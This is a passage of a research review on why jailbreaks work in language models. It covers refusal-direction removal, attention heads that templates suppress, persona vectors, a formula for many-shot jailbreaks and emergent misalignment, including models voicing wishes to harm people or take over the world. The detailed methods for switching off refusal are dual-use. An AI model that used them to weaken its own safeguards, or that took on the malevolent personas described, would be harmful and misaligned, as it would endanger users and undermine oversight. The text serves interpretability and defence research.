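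"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" reports that models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers when one direction was removed from their activations. Adding that direction made models refuse harmless requests. One Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous.

The removal experiment matters most here because the models wrote out harmful answers in full without demonstrations, jailbreak text or extra training on compliant answers. Harmful compliance evidently doesn't require a comply task. The models' other abilities barely changed. Llama 3 70B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from 79.9 to 79.8. But scores dropped consistently on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. TruthfulQA includes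 questions on conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models refuse.

Removing the direction suppresses refusal much more in some models than in others. On a second benchmark, with each developer's default instructions in the prompt, Qwen 72B complied with 78% of harmful requests after the removal, but Llama 2 70B complied with only 4.4%. Something other than the direction evidently kept Llama 2 refusing in that setting. Arditi and colleagues also caution that the name "refusal direction" describes what the direction does, and that it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead.

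### Harm and refusal as separate signals

Because of that ambiguity, a jailbreak that lowers the signal can be interpreted in two ways. If the direction represents harm, the jailbreak makes the request look harmless to the model, but if it represents refusal, the model may detect the harm and answer anyway.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared hidden states at two points in the prompt, using three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The first point was the last token of the user's request. The second was the last token of the whole prompt, after the fixed markers that end the user's turn. Hidden states at the end of the request grouped mostly by whether the request was harmful, even when the model accepted it, while those at the end of the prompt grouped mostly by whether the model refused. Subtracting the average hidden state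 for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, both taken at the end of the request, gave a "harmfulness direction". This was almost unrelated to the refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to harmless requests can cause refusals, so Zhao and colleagues needed a test in which the two would have opposite effects. After each request, they added a question asking whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" as the answer if it could and "No" if it couldn't, so a model that judged the request harmful would have to use the agreeable word. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests switched answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". This is good evidence that the two directions have different functions, though it doesn't rule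 out a small effect of the refusal direction on the model's judgement, which a push towards the word "No" could mask.

Researchers extract function vectors at the last token of the whole prompt, which is also where Zhao and colleagues found the refusal signal. A vector taken there after successful harmful demonstrations will probably reflect low refusal whether or not it also encodes a task.

Zhao and colleagues then measured both signals in successful jailbreaks. Adversarial suffixes (strings of optimised text that an attacker appends to a request) and ready-made templates generally lowered the refusal signal, while the harm signal often stayed high. Persuasive rewording sometimes pushed the harm signal below zero. They also built a detector that flags a prompt whenever its harm signal is positive. It flagged 91–100% of the successful suffix attacks and 42–75% of the persuasive ones, depending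 on the model. It flagged all of the successful template attacks in both Llama models but only 53.5% in Qwen2.

In another experiment, closer to harmful demonstrations, they fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful requests with compliant answers. This is roughly a many-shot jailbreak with the examples stored in the weights instead of the prompt. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but the harm signal hardly changed. Zhao and colleagues report similar results for the refusal representation, which is a problem for the refusal account. If the refusal signal also hardly changed while the models learned to comply, the examples must have changed something else. Examples in a prompt may work differently.

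### The heads that templates suppress

*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) traced the refusal signal to individual attention heads. It measured how much each head contributed to the refusal direction at the end of the prompt for benign requests, harmful requests that the model refused, and the same harmful requests inside a successful jailbreak. Out of about 10,000 attacked prompts, 176 met the criteria for a successful jailbreak on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 378 on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

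An analysis of Llama 3 covered 416 attention heads. Of the heads that responded differently to harmful and benign requests, 80 behaved much the same under attack, 21 contributed less to refusal, and 17 contributed more. Llama 2 showed a similar pattern. The heads that contributed less were mostly in early layers, and those that contributed more were mostly in middle layers.

To test whether the suppression matters, Yin and colleagues artificially suppressed the first group of heads while the model processed plain harmful requests. Harmful compliance rose from about zero to 99.5% in Llama 3 and 83.7% in Llama 2. When they suppressed the same number of random heads instead, compliance was 4.0% and 10.2%. In a preliminary test on Llama-3-70B, compliance rose from about 6% to about 98%, though the researchers had only 40 successful attacks to identify the heads from. They conclude that suppressing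 these heads is sufficient for a jailbreak, but don't claim that real attacks work only this way.

This strongly supports weakened refusal as a possible mechanism, but the intervention pushed each head's output against refusal, so it is partly a local version of Arditi and colleagues' removal experiment. Random heads are also a weak baseline. A stronger one would be to suppress the harm-sensitive heads that attacks don't affect. This would test whether the 21 heads are special or whether suppressing any heads that promote refusal has the same effect.

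In at least some cases, a jailbroken model has information about the harm in a prompt and answers anyway, which counts against the common idea that jailbreaks work by hiding harm from the model. Yin and colleagues built a detector that reads internal activations and needs no training. On SALAD-Bench, a set of attacks, it scored 0.976 out of 1 in Gemma-2B, compared with 0.270 when they used the model's own refusals to classify the prompts. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that a monitor reading the harm signal in a small Qwen model caught every attacked harmful prompt with no false alarms.

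The strengthened heads are weaker evidence for this than Yin and colleagues suggest. The researchers measured how much these heads contributed to the refusal direction, not to a separate harmfulness direction. When they traced the contributions back to particular words, they found that the harmful request had about the same effect on both groups of heads. The difference came from the template, which pushed the suppressed heads down by about 1.5 standard deviations and the strengthened heads up by about as much. The strengthened heads may therefore be responding more to suspicious wording than to harm. The refusal-related activity in later layers persisted under attack, but it fell by 44% in Llama 2 and 28% in Llama 3.

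### Different attacks, different signals

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the harmfulness and refusal directions under three kinds of attack on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The Llama results are below, and Qwen showed similar patterns.

| Attack | Harm signal before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer | Signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the model a persona | Active | Suppressed | Both strong |
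| Rewording the request | Suppressed | Active | Both strong |
| Disguising the request as code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Both weaker |

The persona attack fits the refusal account well, but the rewording attack doesn't, because the model complied even though the refusal signal was active. Perhaps refusal needs both signals, or perhaps a projection onto one direction is too crude a measure of whether the model is about to refuse. In either case, a lowered refusal direction can't fully explain every attack. For rewording, the older idea that a jailbreak hides the harm seems about right, at least until the model starts writing.

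Chua and colleagues think the signals return during the answer because recognition comes too late to change the answer. They then trained models to activate the two signals together on harmful requests, which cut the average attack success rate by a factor of about 4.7 in both models. This suggests that the gap between the signals is a real weakness. But the training also rewarded explicit refusals, so coupling the signals may not account for all of the improvement.

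*JailbreakLens* (2024) found that every jailbreak it tested suppressed components that promote refusal and strengthened components that promote an affirmative answer. If these are separate mechanisms, jailbreaks add something as well as weakening refusal. But refusing and affirming may be two ends of one scale, in which case both changes are the same effect.

### Does this apply to harmful demonstrations?

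Nearly all of this evidence comes from templates, suffixes and rewritten requests. A template can interfere with refusal without giving the model anything to learn, whereas a many-shot prompt contains hundreds of examples of harmful compliance. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Chua and colleagues tested many-shot jailbreaks in these measurements. Yin and colleagues included some but didn't report them separately, so the head suppression they found could come almost entirely from the other attacks.

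Findings from a few models may also not generalise. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave small models the same safety training after separate pretraining runs. Among pairs of models from different runs on the same data, only 27% had the same most effective attack template. If the effective attacks vary this much, their mechanisms may vary too.

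A defender of the refusal account can reply that every jailbreak has to get past refusal somehow. Arditi and colleagues' study of a single adversarial suffix in Qwen 1.8B suggests how a long prompt might do this. The suffix drew the attention of the heads that contribute most to refusal away from the harmful request, and the refusal signal fell to about the level seen for harmless requests. Hundreds of examples might have the same effect by leaving less attention for the final request. In Anil and colleagues' toy model, the same dilution lets a comply signal grow, so both accounts are compatible with harmful compliance rising smoothly as examples accumulate.

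Dilution alone can't explain many-shot jailbreaking, though. The examples contain harmful questions too, so a head that detects harm should have plenty to detect in a longer prompt. Length alone also wouldn't explain why Anil and colleagues found that examples on a broad mix of topics carried over to requests about deception, while examples about discrimination did not. The compliant answers would themselves have to weaken refusal, in a way that depends on their topic, which brings the refusal account closer to the idea that the model learns something from the examples.

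The most direct evidence would come from measuring the refusal direction at the last token as the number of harmful examples grows. No published study appears to have done this, though one could easily have been missed in such a large literature. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* describes the expected drift away from refusal, but it is unclear how much of that drift is along Arditi and colleagues' direction. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) finds that harmful compliance rises with the number and share of harmful demonstrations, but explains this as the model updating its beliefs from evidence.

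*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) provides another partial comparison, using conversations that escalate gradually. The final requests formed their own cluster when the model saw them alone, but moved towards the benign cluster when earlier turns came before them. The paper suggests that the model stays in the benign region because each turn lacks explicit harmful context. That explanation doesn't apply to many-shot jailbreaks, where every example is openly harmful.

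A harder problem is that many-shot prompts can change behaviour that has little to do with refusal, such as how a model answers Anil and colleagues' personality questions. Weakened refusal could explain why a model answers such a question at all, but not why it gives the malevolent answer. Preliminary experiments by Arditi and colleagues suggest that removing the refusal direction leaves a model's personality unchanged. The refusal account could still be right about dangerous requests, but the personality results would then need a separate explanation, even though they follow similar curves.

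### What the refusal account predicts

Suppose an experimenter extracts a vector $v$ from harmful demonstrations and finds that adding it to a clean prompt increases harmful compliance. She can split it into a part along the refusal direction and a remainder:

$$v = (v \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r} + v_{\perp}$$

If the refusal account is right, $v \cdot \hat{r}$ should be negative, meaning that the vector works against refusal, and the component of $v$ along $\hat{r}$ should produce nearly all of the effect. Adding the remainder $v_{\perp}$ alone should do almost nothing. On the task account, adding $v_{\perp}$ should still make the model more compliant. The overlap between $v$ and $\hat{r}$ wouldn't distinguish the two accounts by itself, because a real comply task might also lower refusal.

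Yin and colleagues acknowledge that a single refusal direction is only a first approximation and that refusal may occupy several. In that case, $v_{\perp}$ could still contain some of the push against refusal, which would look like a comply task. A fair test would remove all the known refusal directions from $v$. It should also check for safety features that the jailbreak has suppressed, since methods that select features active on a prompt can miss them, according to *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026).

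If the vector only weakens refusal, it should also leave answers to harmless questions roughly unchanged, whereas an antonym vector changes the answer to almost any suitable word. The exceptions would be harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses, which it should now answer. The vector should have little effect on a base model without refusal training. If it instead made the model answer in the manner of the demonstrations, or treat unrelated text as a request to fulfil, weakened refusal wouldn't fully explain its effect.

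If many-shot prompts work by weakening refusal, the refusal signal at the last token should fall as harmful compliance rises, and restoring the signal should bring refusal back. The experimenter would have to raise it no higher than its level on the clean prompt, because a strong enough signal makes a model refuse even harmless questions, such as one about yoga. If the model still complied at that level, weakened refusal along this direction could not explain the jailbreak.

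## The case that harmful demonstrations change the persona the model adopts

On the persona account, the model treats the demonstrations as evidence about who is speaking. If the assistant in a prompt has already answered fifty dangerous questions, its next reply probably comes from someone who answers dangerous questions, and a model trained to predict text will continue accordingly. Harmful compliance is then one consequence of the character the model has inferred, and that character should affect other behavior too, including replies to questions that have nothing to do with danger. The account would also explain the malevolent answers to Anil and colleagues' personality questions.

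Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe the general idea in *The Persona Selection Model*, though they don't claim it is original. A model first learns to imitate the many real and fictional people in its training text. Later training refines one character, the Assistant, and chatbot users mostly talk to that character. To predict the effect of a training example, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give that answer to that question. They expect training to move the Assistant towards that sort of character. The persona account applies the same reasoning to examples in a prompt.

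Developers once turned raw text predictors into rudimentary assistants with a prompt alone. Marks and colleagues mention one such prompt from 2021 that contained fourteen conversations with a helpful assistant. A many-shot jailbreak has the same structure, with harmful answers in place of helpful ones. If fourteen conversations can establish a helpful character, a few hundred harmful ones could plausibly establish a different character, although in a chat model they have to compete with the character established by training.

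The persona account fits some jailbreaks badly. An optimised suffix looks like gibberish, and it is hard to imagine a character who becomes more obliging when a request ends in gibberish. Marks and colleagues suggest that such suffixes exploit bugs in the model, making it portray the Assistant poorly. They may be right, but an appeal to bugs could explain away almost any counterexample. Demonstrations are a fairer test because, unlike these suffixes, they contain evidence about a speaker.

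### What a persona direction is

Researchers can look for character inside a model in much the same way as they look for refusal. The standard method comes from *Persona Vectors* by Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025). As *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes it, the experimenter writes one prompt that elicits a trait, such as evil, and another that suppresses it. The model generates answers under both prompts, the experimenter discards those that fail a scoring threshold, and the difference between the two averages is the persona vector:

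$$d_\tau = \frac{1}{|Y_\tau^{+}|}\sum_{y \in Y_\tau^{+}} h(y) \;-\; \frac{1}{|Y_\tau^{-}|}\sum_{y \in Y_\tau^{-}} h(y)$$

Here $\tau$ is the trait, $Y_\tau^{+}$ and $Y_\tau^{-}$ are the answers that show it and lack it, and $h(y)$ stands for the model's activations on answer $y$ at a chosen layer. The calculation is the same as for the refusal direction, but it compares two ways of answering rather than two kinds of request.

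According to Marks and colleagues, Chen and colleagues found vectors for evil, flattery and a tendency to make things up, and adding a vector produced the corresponding behaviour. Training data, system prompts and examples in the prompt could all shift the model along these directions. The persona account depends on the effect of examples. However, the examples in that work showed the trait itself, and a polite, competent answer to a dangerous question is not obviously an example of evil.

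Marks and colleagues also describe work by Lu and colleagues (2025) on an "Assistant Axis", a direction that separates the usual assistant character from others. The axis exists in models before chat training. Some conversations, such as emotional ones, make a chat model drift away from the assistant end, so context can change a model's apparent character even when it contains no task demonstrations.

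Attention could carry a persona to the last token much as it carries a function vector. *Steering at the Source* (2026) tracks persona directions through the layers of two chat models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. In both, the direction changes gradually at first, turns sharply after the output of one attention module, and then stays stable up to the last layer. So even if harmful demonstrations act through a few attention heads, those heads could be carrying a persona rather than a task.

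### An equation for belief in a persona

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned the idea of demonstrations as evidence into a formula. Let $c$ be a persona, $c'$ everything else the model might express, and $x$ the examples in the prompt. Bayes' rule gives the odds in favour of the persona:

$$\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \frac{p(c)}{p(c')} \cdot \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}$$

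Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of two terms. The first, $b$, is the log odds of the persona before any examples, and it is strongly negative if training has suppressed that persona. The second is the evidence from the examples. An ideal reasoner would give $N$ equally informative examples the same weight, so this term would grow in proportion to $N$.

Language models get less out of each further example. To allow for this, Bigelow and colleagues borrowed the power law that other researchers had measured for in-context learning. They assumed that the model's avoidable error on example number $n$ is $An^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and added this up over all examples:

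$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} A n^{-\alpha} \approx \frac{A}{1-\alpha}\,N^{1-\alpha} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets how much evidence the examples carry, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly later ones lose weight. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, doubling the evidence takes four times as many examples.

Steering enters as a third term. Suppose the hidden state contains an amount $\beta$ of the persona's direction, and the log odds rise in a straight line with $\beta$. Adding the direction with strength $m$ changes $\beta$ to $\beta + m$, which raises the log odds by $a \cdot m$, where $a$ converts steering strength into log odds. The size of the shift doesn't depend on the prompt, so Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering as a change in the model's prior belief. The whole formula is

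$$\log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = a m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

If $L$ is the value of the right-hand side, the probability of an answer that matches the persona is $1/(1+e^{-L})$. As $N$ grows, this probability stays low, then climbs steeply, then levels off near one. It passes 50% when $L$ is zero, and solving for $N$ gives the crossover point:

$$N^{*} = \left[-\frac{a m + b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

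The formula applies when $am + b$ is negative. Otherwise the model already favours the persona without examples.

In an invented example with $b = -6$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, $N^{*} = 6^2 = 36$ without steering. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds lowers $N^{*}$ to $4^2 = 16$.

| Examples in the prompt | Persona answers, no steering | Persona answers, steering worth +2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 1.8% |
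| 4 | 1.8% | 11.9% |
| 16 | 11.9% | 50.0% |
| 36 | 50.0% | 88.1% |
| 64 | 88.1% | 98.2% |

This steering has an effect on a clean prompt that is easy to miss, yet it more than halves the number of examples needed. If the formula holds, a vector that does little on a clean prompt may still encode something important, so it would be worth also testing the vector on prompts with a few demonstrations.

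In this formula, safety training could lower either $b$ or $\gamma$. Lowering $b$ from −6 to −8 moves the crossover from 36 examples to 64, but a long enough prompt still reaches it. The harmlessness training of Anil and colleagues had much the same effect. The flatter slope that Ackerman and Panickssery achieved looks more like a fall in $\gamma$, as if the model had learned to treat a dialogue pasted into its prompt as weak evidence about its own character.

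### How well the equation fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism, and the belief that life has no meaning. Each persona had 1,000 yes/no questions about whether the model would make a given statement. "Yes" matched the persona in half of them, so a model couldn't succeed by learning to agree with everything. They varied the number of examples from 0 to 128 and the strength of steering, and averaged the answers over 100 prompts at each length. They then fitted $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ separately for each persona and model.

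In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.98, averaged over the five personas. Predicted and observed crossover points correlated at 0.97. These two correlations were 0.98 and 0.91 in Qwen-2.5-7B, and both were 0.97 in Gemma-2-9B. In Llama-3.1-70B, which took on the personas after only a few examples, the correlation with behaviour was 0.98.

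These numbers are impressive for a fit with four constants, but the test was weaker than it appears. The held-out data covered new steering strengths but no new personas or longer prompts. The fit also assumed, based on earlier measurements, that later examples carry less weight. Long stretches of the data are near 100%, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The finding that the effects of examples and steering add up in log odds is more informative, because the two could have interacted in some other way. However, strong steering pushed answers towards chance, and steering had no clear effect in one further model, phi-4-mini.

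The formula also fits a task with no persona in it, which is a harder problem for the persona account. Bigelow and colleagues gave the model sentences from financial news with the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" permuted, so that it had to learn a new mapping. The formula's predictions correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.96, although learning took many more examples than for the personas. The equation describes how evidence for $c$ builds up, but $c$ need not be a character. It could equally be the comply task, and a trained tendency to refuse could be part of what makes $b$ negative.

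Answering a questionnaire also differs from complying with a harmful request. A model that agrees with a callous statement only has to say "yes", not write dangerous instructions, and it may never have been close to refusing. Bigelow and colleagues present their crossover formula as a prediction for many-shot jailbreaking, but they didn't test it on dangerous requests. They also found that steering vectors computed with several examples in the prompt worked less well than vectors computed from a single question, which is not what we would expect if more examples added more of the persona to the vector.

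### Misalignment that spreads

Better evidence for a change of character would be behaviour that spreads beyond what the examples show. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found such behaviour after fine-tuning models to write insecure code. The models began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Marks and colleagues attribute this to a change of character, because someone who slips vulnerabilities into a stranger's code is probably not a decent and competent assistant. They point out that the effect disappears when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, which fits this explanation, since writing the same code on request doesn't suggest bad character.

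Some evidence also comes from inside the model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that became more active after such training. Misaligned behaviour increased when they raised the feature's activity and decreased when they lowered it. The feature also responded to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives weaker support. It describes experiments in which a few good examples seemed to cure the misalignment almost at once, but the researchers later traced much of that effect to differences in response length. They consider the phenomenon brittle and found only limited evidence for a stable internal signature.

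All of this concerns training, but Afonin and colleagues (2026) reported that narrow examples of misaligned answers in a prompt can have a similar effect, making models misaligned on unrelated questions. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises their explanation as a conflict between staying safe and following the context. That explanation is compatible with a change of persona but doesn't require one.

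Liu and colleagues then tested whether the spread comes from the harmful text itself or from how the prompt presents it. They drew ten separate sets of eight examples of reckless advice for each of two topics, finance and extreme sports. One version of each set presented the advice as an assistant's answers to users' questions, followed by an empty slot for the next answer. The other presented the same words as excerpts from documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro then answered 64 questions, and another model judged which replies were coherent and misaligned.

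| Advice in the prompt | Misaligned, as demonstrations | Misaligned, as documents | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 30.6% | 0.6% | 30.0 |
| Extreme sports | 32.3% | 0.8% | 31.6 |

The gap appeared in all ten sets for both topics. It hardly shrank when Liu and colleagues kept only the 35 questions unrelated to money, physical risk, health or crime. Human raters who didn't know which prompt had produced a reply found a similar difference. In one case, a user asked about feeling isolated after moving abroad. Gemini recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family back home when it had seen the demonstrations, but suggested learning the language gradually when it had seen the documents.

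The persona account predicts this because an assistant's own answers are evidence about the assistant, while excerpts from a document are evidence about its author. The comply task explains it less well. The users in these examples asked for ordinary advice, so there was little for a model to refuse, and a willingness to answer harmful requests wouldn't make its advice about loneliness worse.

However, the effect was weak or absent in many models. Grok 4.1 showed smaller gaps, of 10.9 points for finance and 12.5 for examples of false beliefs. Kimi K2.5 showed a weak effect for false beliefs and practically none for finance. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers, but they were tested with only 32 answers per condition. A model with a true rate of around 10% could still give zero misaligned answers out of 32, so these tests could have missed an effect as weak as Grok's.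 Several open models from the Qwen and Mistral families also showed no consistent gap, even with 128 examples in some runs. They mostly refused or became incoherent.

More examples didn't always increase misalignment in Gemini either. With two to eight examples of reckless financial advice, about 40% of its replies to the 64 questions were misaligned. The rate fell to 27% with 16 examples and 8% with 64, as refusals became more common. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, further examples can only strengthen belief in the persona. Liu and colleagues used a single set of examples for this test, so the content of the later ones may explain the drop. But the result fits poorly with any simple account in which hundreds of examples gradually weaken the Assistant persona.

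### When the task is to continue

The framing result might also occur without the model adopting a character. A list of answers with an empty slot at the end prompts the model to continue in the same way, and "continue this behaviour" could itself be a task.

In one control, Liu and colleagues presented the harmful advice as a log of an assistant's earlier answers and did not ask Gemini to continue it. Only 3.9% of its replies were misaligned. An explicit instruction to continue raised the rate to 52.3%. When they presented the advice as documents, the same instruction raised the rate from 0% to 68.0%. With safe advice, the instruction produced no misaligned replies. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction-following would produce this pattern, since following examples does harm only when the examples are bad.

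The low rate of misalignment without the instruction is a problem for the persona account. If the model infers who is speaking from what the speaker has said, the assistant's own earlier answers should be about the best evidence it has. Liu and colleagues also placed the harmful answers in genuine earlier turns of a conversation, rather than in a log, and at most 4.8% of replies from either Gemini or Grok were misaligned until they added the instruction. Eight examples were enough when the prompt laid them out as demonstrations, which counts against the objection that eight are too few to displace a well-trained Assistant.

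An experiment on Gemini favours the persona account. A prompt that described a misaligned persona, with no examples, made 68.8% of replies misaligned in the finance setting and 42.2% in the sports setting, compared with 41.4% and 23.4% for demonstrations. Adopting a persona is therefore enough to produce this kind of behaviour, although demonstrations may produce it in another way.

Results from Grok also give some support to the persona explanation. Liu and colleagues put the same harmful text either in the assistant's earlier turns or in the output of a software tool, and told the model to continue the pattern. With financial advice, 35.2% of Grok's replies were misaligned when the text came from the assistant and 1.0% when it came from the tool. A tool's output isn't evidence about the assistant's character, so the difference is easier to explain if Grok was tracking who had spoken than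 if it was only following the instruction to continue. Gemini's rates were similar in the two conditions (52.4% and 44.8%), which fits instruction-following better than a change of persona, so the two models may work differently.

Liu and colleagues also looked for an internal direction behind the effect in the open model gpt-oss-20B. They found one that was more active when a prompt combined harmful content with an invitation to continue, and it carried over from finance to sports. But adding it didn't induce misalignment, and steering against it didn't reduce misalignment any more clearly than steering against control directions did, so they make no causal claim about it.

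### Steering with a vector from bad behaviour

There is causal evidence for vectors that come from training. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on insecure code and ran the original and fine-tuned versions on the same prompts. They then added the average difference in activations to the original model as a vector. In Qwen3.5-27B, the share of coherent harmful answers on two sets of harmful requests rose from 0% to 23% and 35%. In Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 2% to 20% on one set and from 4% to 34% on the other. Vectors from training on secure code caused no comparable rise, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the effect.

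So a vector derived from one narrow kind of bad behaviour can cause harmful compliance on clean prompts about quite different things. If the persona account is right, a vector from harmful demonstrations should do roughly this. But both test sets consist of requests that the original models almost always declined, so a vector that only weakened refusal would have raised the same numbers. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter would have to test questions that no model refuses.

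A bad character and harmful compliance also may not go together. Cao and colleagues cite later work by Betley and colleagues, who distinguish emergent misalignment from an ordinary jailbreak because a misaligned model may still refuse direct requests for harmful help. Since a model can evidently express nasty views and still refuse harmful requests, inferring a malevolent speaker may not be enough to make it comply.

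### What the persona account predicts

If a vector from harmful demonstrations carries a persona, it should change the model's answers even to harmless questions on unrelated subjects. When it is added to a clean prompt that asks how to cope with loneliness or what makes a good holiday, the answer might become reckless or contemptuous. A vector that only weakens refusal, or one for the comply task, should leave the answer unchanged because the model was going to answer anyway.

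Some findings about other vectors offer indirect support for this view. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes persona vectors as changing a model's behaviour in almost all contexts. According to Cao and colleagues, Dunefsky and Cohan (2025) found that vectors which steered a model towards writing vulnerable code also elicited harmful replies to unrelated open-ended questions, whereas Korznikov and colleagues (2025) saw only limited spread between domains with the vectors they tested. None of these vectors came from many-shot jailbreaks.

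The prediction depends on which persona the demonstrations suggest. Liu and colleagues' examples show an assistant giving bad advice to people who trusted it, which suggests a bad character. The assistant in a many-shot jailbreak gives users what they asked for. It could be malicious, or it could be friendly, competent and far too obliging. An over-obliging assistant would answer harmless questions much as the ordinary one does, so a vector for that persona would be very hard to tell apart from a vector for the comply task. The persona account is a separate hypothesis only if the inferred persona has traits beyond a willingness to answer.

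An experimenter could test whether harmful demonstrations change the model's persona by varying their tone while keeping their questions fixed. If the model infers a character from the demonstrations, a vector from cold and gleeful answers should make its replies to harmless questions colder, and a vector from courteous answers should not, even if both raise harmful compliance equally. A second test would compare a vector from compliant answers to dangerous questions with one from reckless answers to ordinary questions. If both sets of demonstrations evoke the same malevolent persona, the two vectors should point in similar directions and have similar effects on replies to harmless questions.

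If harmful demonstrations change the persona the model adopts, the same harmful text should yield a much weaker vector when it is presented as third-party excerpts than as an assistant's answers. A short description of the persona should yield a similar vector without any demonstrations. The vector should also overlap with persona directions found independently, and removing that overlap should reduce harmful compliance. Unlike a vector that only weakens refusal, it should change the tone of a base model's answers, because a base model can already imitate many characters.

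Any change in harmless answers would need to be compared with the effects of vectors of the same size taken from long, friendly dialogues and of random vectors, because strong steering can make a model incoherent, and incoherent advice may look like bad advice. Scoring coherence separately from alignment, as Liu and colleagues do, would help. If harmful compliance rose under these controls and the harmless answers kept their usual content and tone, the demonstrations would have changed which requests the model answers without noticeably changing its character.

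## Whether benign and harmful examples of compliance teach the same thing

An assistant complies with a request whether it explains how to bake bread or how to do something dangerous. If demonstrations taught a general comply task, "answer whatever the user asks", benign and harmful examples would be interchangeable. A narrow comply task, "answer harmful requests", would need harmful examples, because a helpful answer to a harmless question doesn't show what the assistant does when it has a reason to refuse. Mixing the two kinds of example in one prompt is a way to tell these tasks apart without access to the model's internals. Dai and Patel's *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* reports such an experiment from June 2026.

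### Three ways to count examples

Let $N_b$ be the number of benign examples in the prompt and $N_h$ the number of harmful ones. The assistant answers the question in all of them. Dai and Patel compared three hypotheses about the probability $P$ that the model then complies with a new harmful request:

$$\text{total count: } P = f(N_b + N_h) \qquad \text{harmful count: } P = f(N_h) \qquad \text{joint count: } P = f(N_b, N_h)$$

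The total-count hypothesis corresponds to the general comply task. Under the harmful-count hypothesis, benign examples have no effect because the model already answers harmless questions. The joint-count hypothesis allows benign and harmful examples to both matter, but in different ways. Benign examples may then raise harmful compliance, which the paper calls amplification, or lower it, which the paper calls dilution.

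The experiment used four open chat models: Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-OSS-20B. The benign example questions came from a collection of general conversations. An altered copy of GPT-OSS-20B that no longer refuses wrote the answers to both the benign and the harmful example questions. The examples appeared as earlier turns of the conversation, with the benign ones first. Dai and Patel then asked 1,404 harmful questions from three benchmarks, each with two random draws of examples, which gave 2,808 responses per mixture. They used the classifier WildGuard to identify refusals and counted any other response as compliance, even if it was vague or useless.

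The first experiment held the total number of examples fixed, at six values from 4 to 128, and varied the harmful share from none to all. If only the total mattered, compliance would have stayed flat. In Llama, OLMo and Gemma, it generally rose with the harmful share, and at all six totals a chi-squared test rejected the hypothesis that only the total matters. In GPT-OSS-20B, compliance stayed low and the differences were small, though significant at four of the six totals.

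Benign and harmful examples could also differ in length or topic, so Dai and Patel repeated the test with two other benign pools. One contained harmless questions on safety-related subjects, and the other contained the harmful requests rewritten to have a harmless aim but roughly the same sentence structure. The trends in Llama, OLMo and Gemma stayed the same, which is good evidence that these models respond to the harmfulness of the request. In GPT-OSS-20B, the rewritten requests produced no significant difference at any total, so the paper's claim that all four models distinguish the two kinds of example seems too strong. GPT-OSS-20B barely responded to either kind. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that it performs about as well as the company's o4-mini on a standard jailbreak test.

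### What adding benign examples does

To separate the harmful-count and joint-count hypotheses, Dai and Patel fixed the number of harmful examples at 8, 16 or 32 and added benign ones. They fitted a logistic regression to the results:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log(N_h + 1) + \beta_2 \log(N_b + 1)$$

The coefficient $\beta_2$ measures the effect of benign examples when the number of harmful ones stays the same. It should be zero if only harmful examples matter, positive under amplification and negative under dilution. For a model that complies half the time without benign examples, the last column below gives the compliance rate calculated from the fitted formula after adding 32 of them. These rates are illustrations, not measurements.

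| Model | Compliance on a clean prompt | $\beta_2$ | 50% compliance would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.178 | 35% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | −0.201 | 33% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | −0.012 (not significant) | 49% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.032 | 53% |

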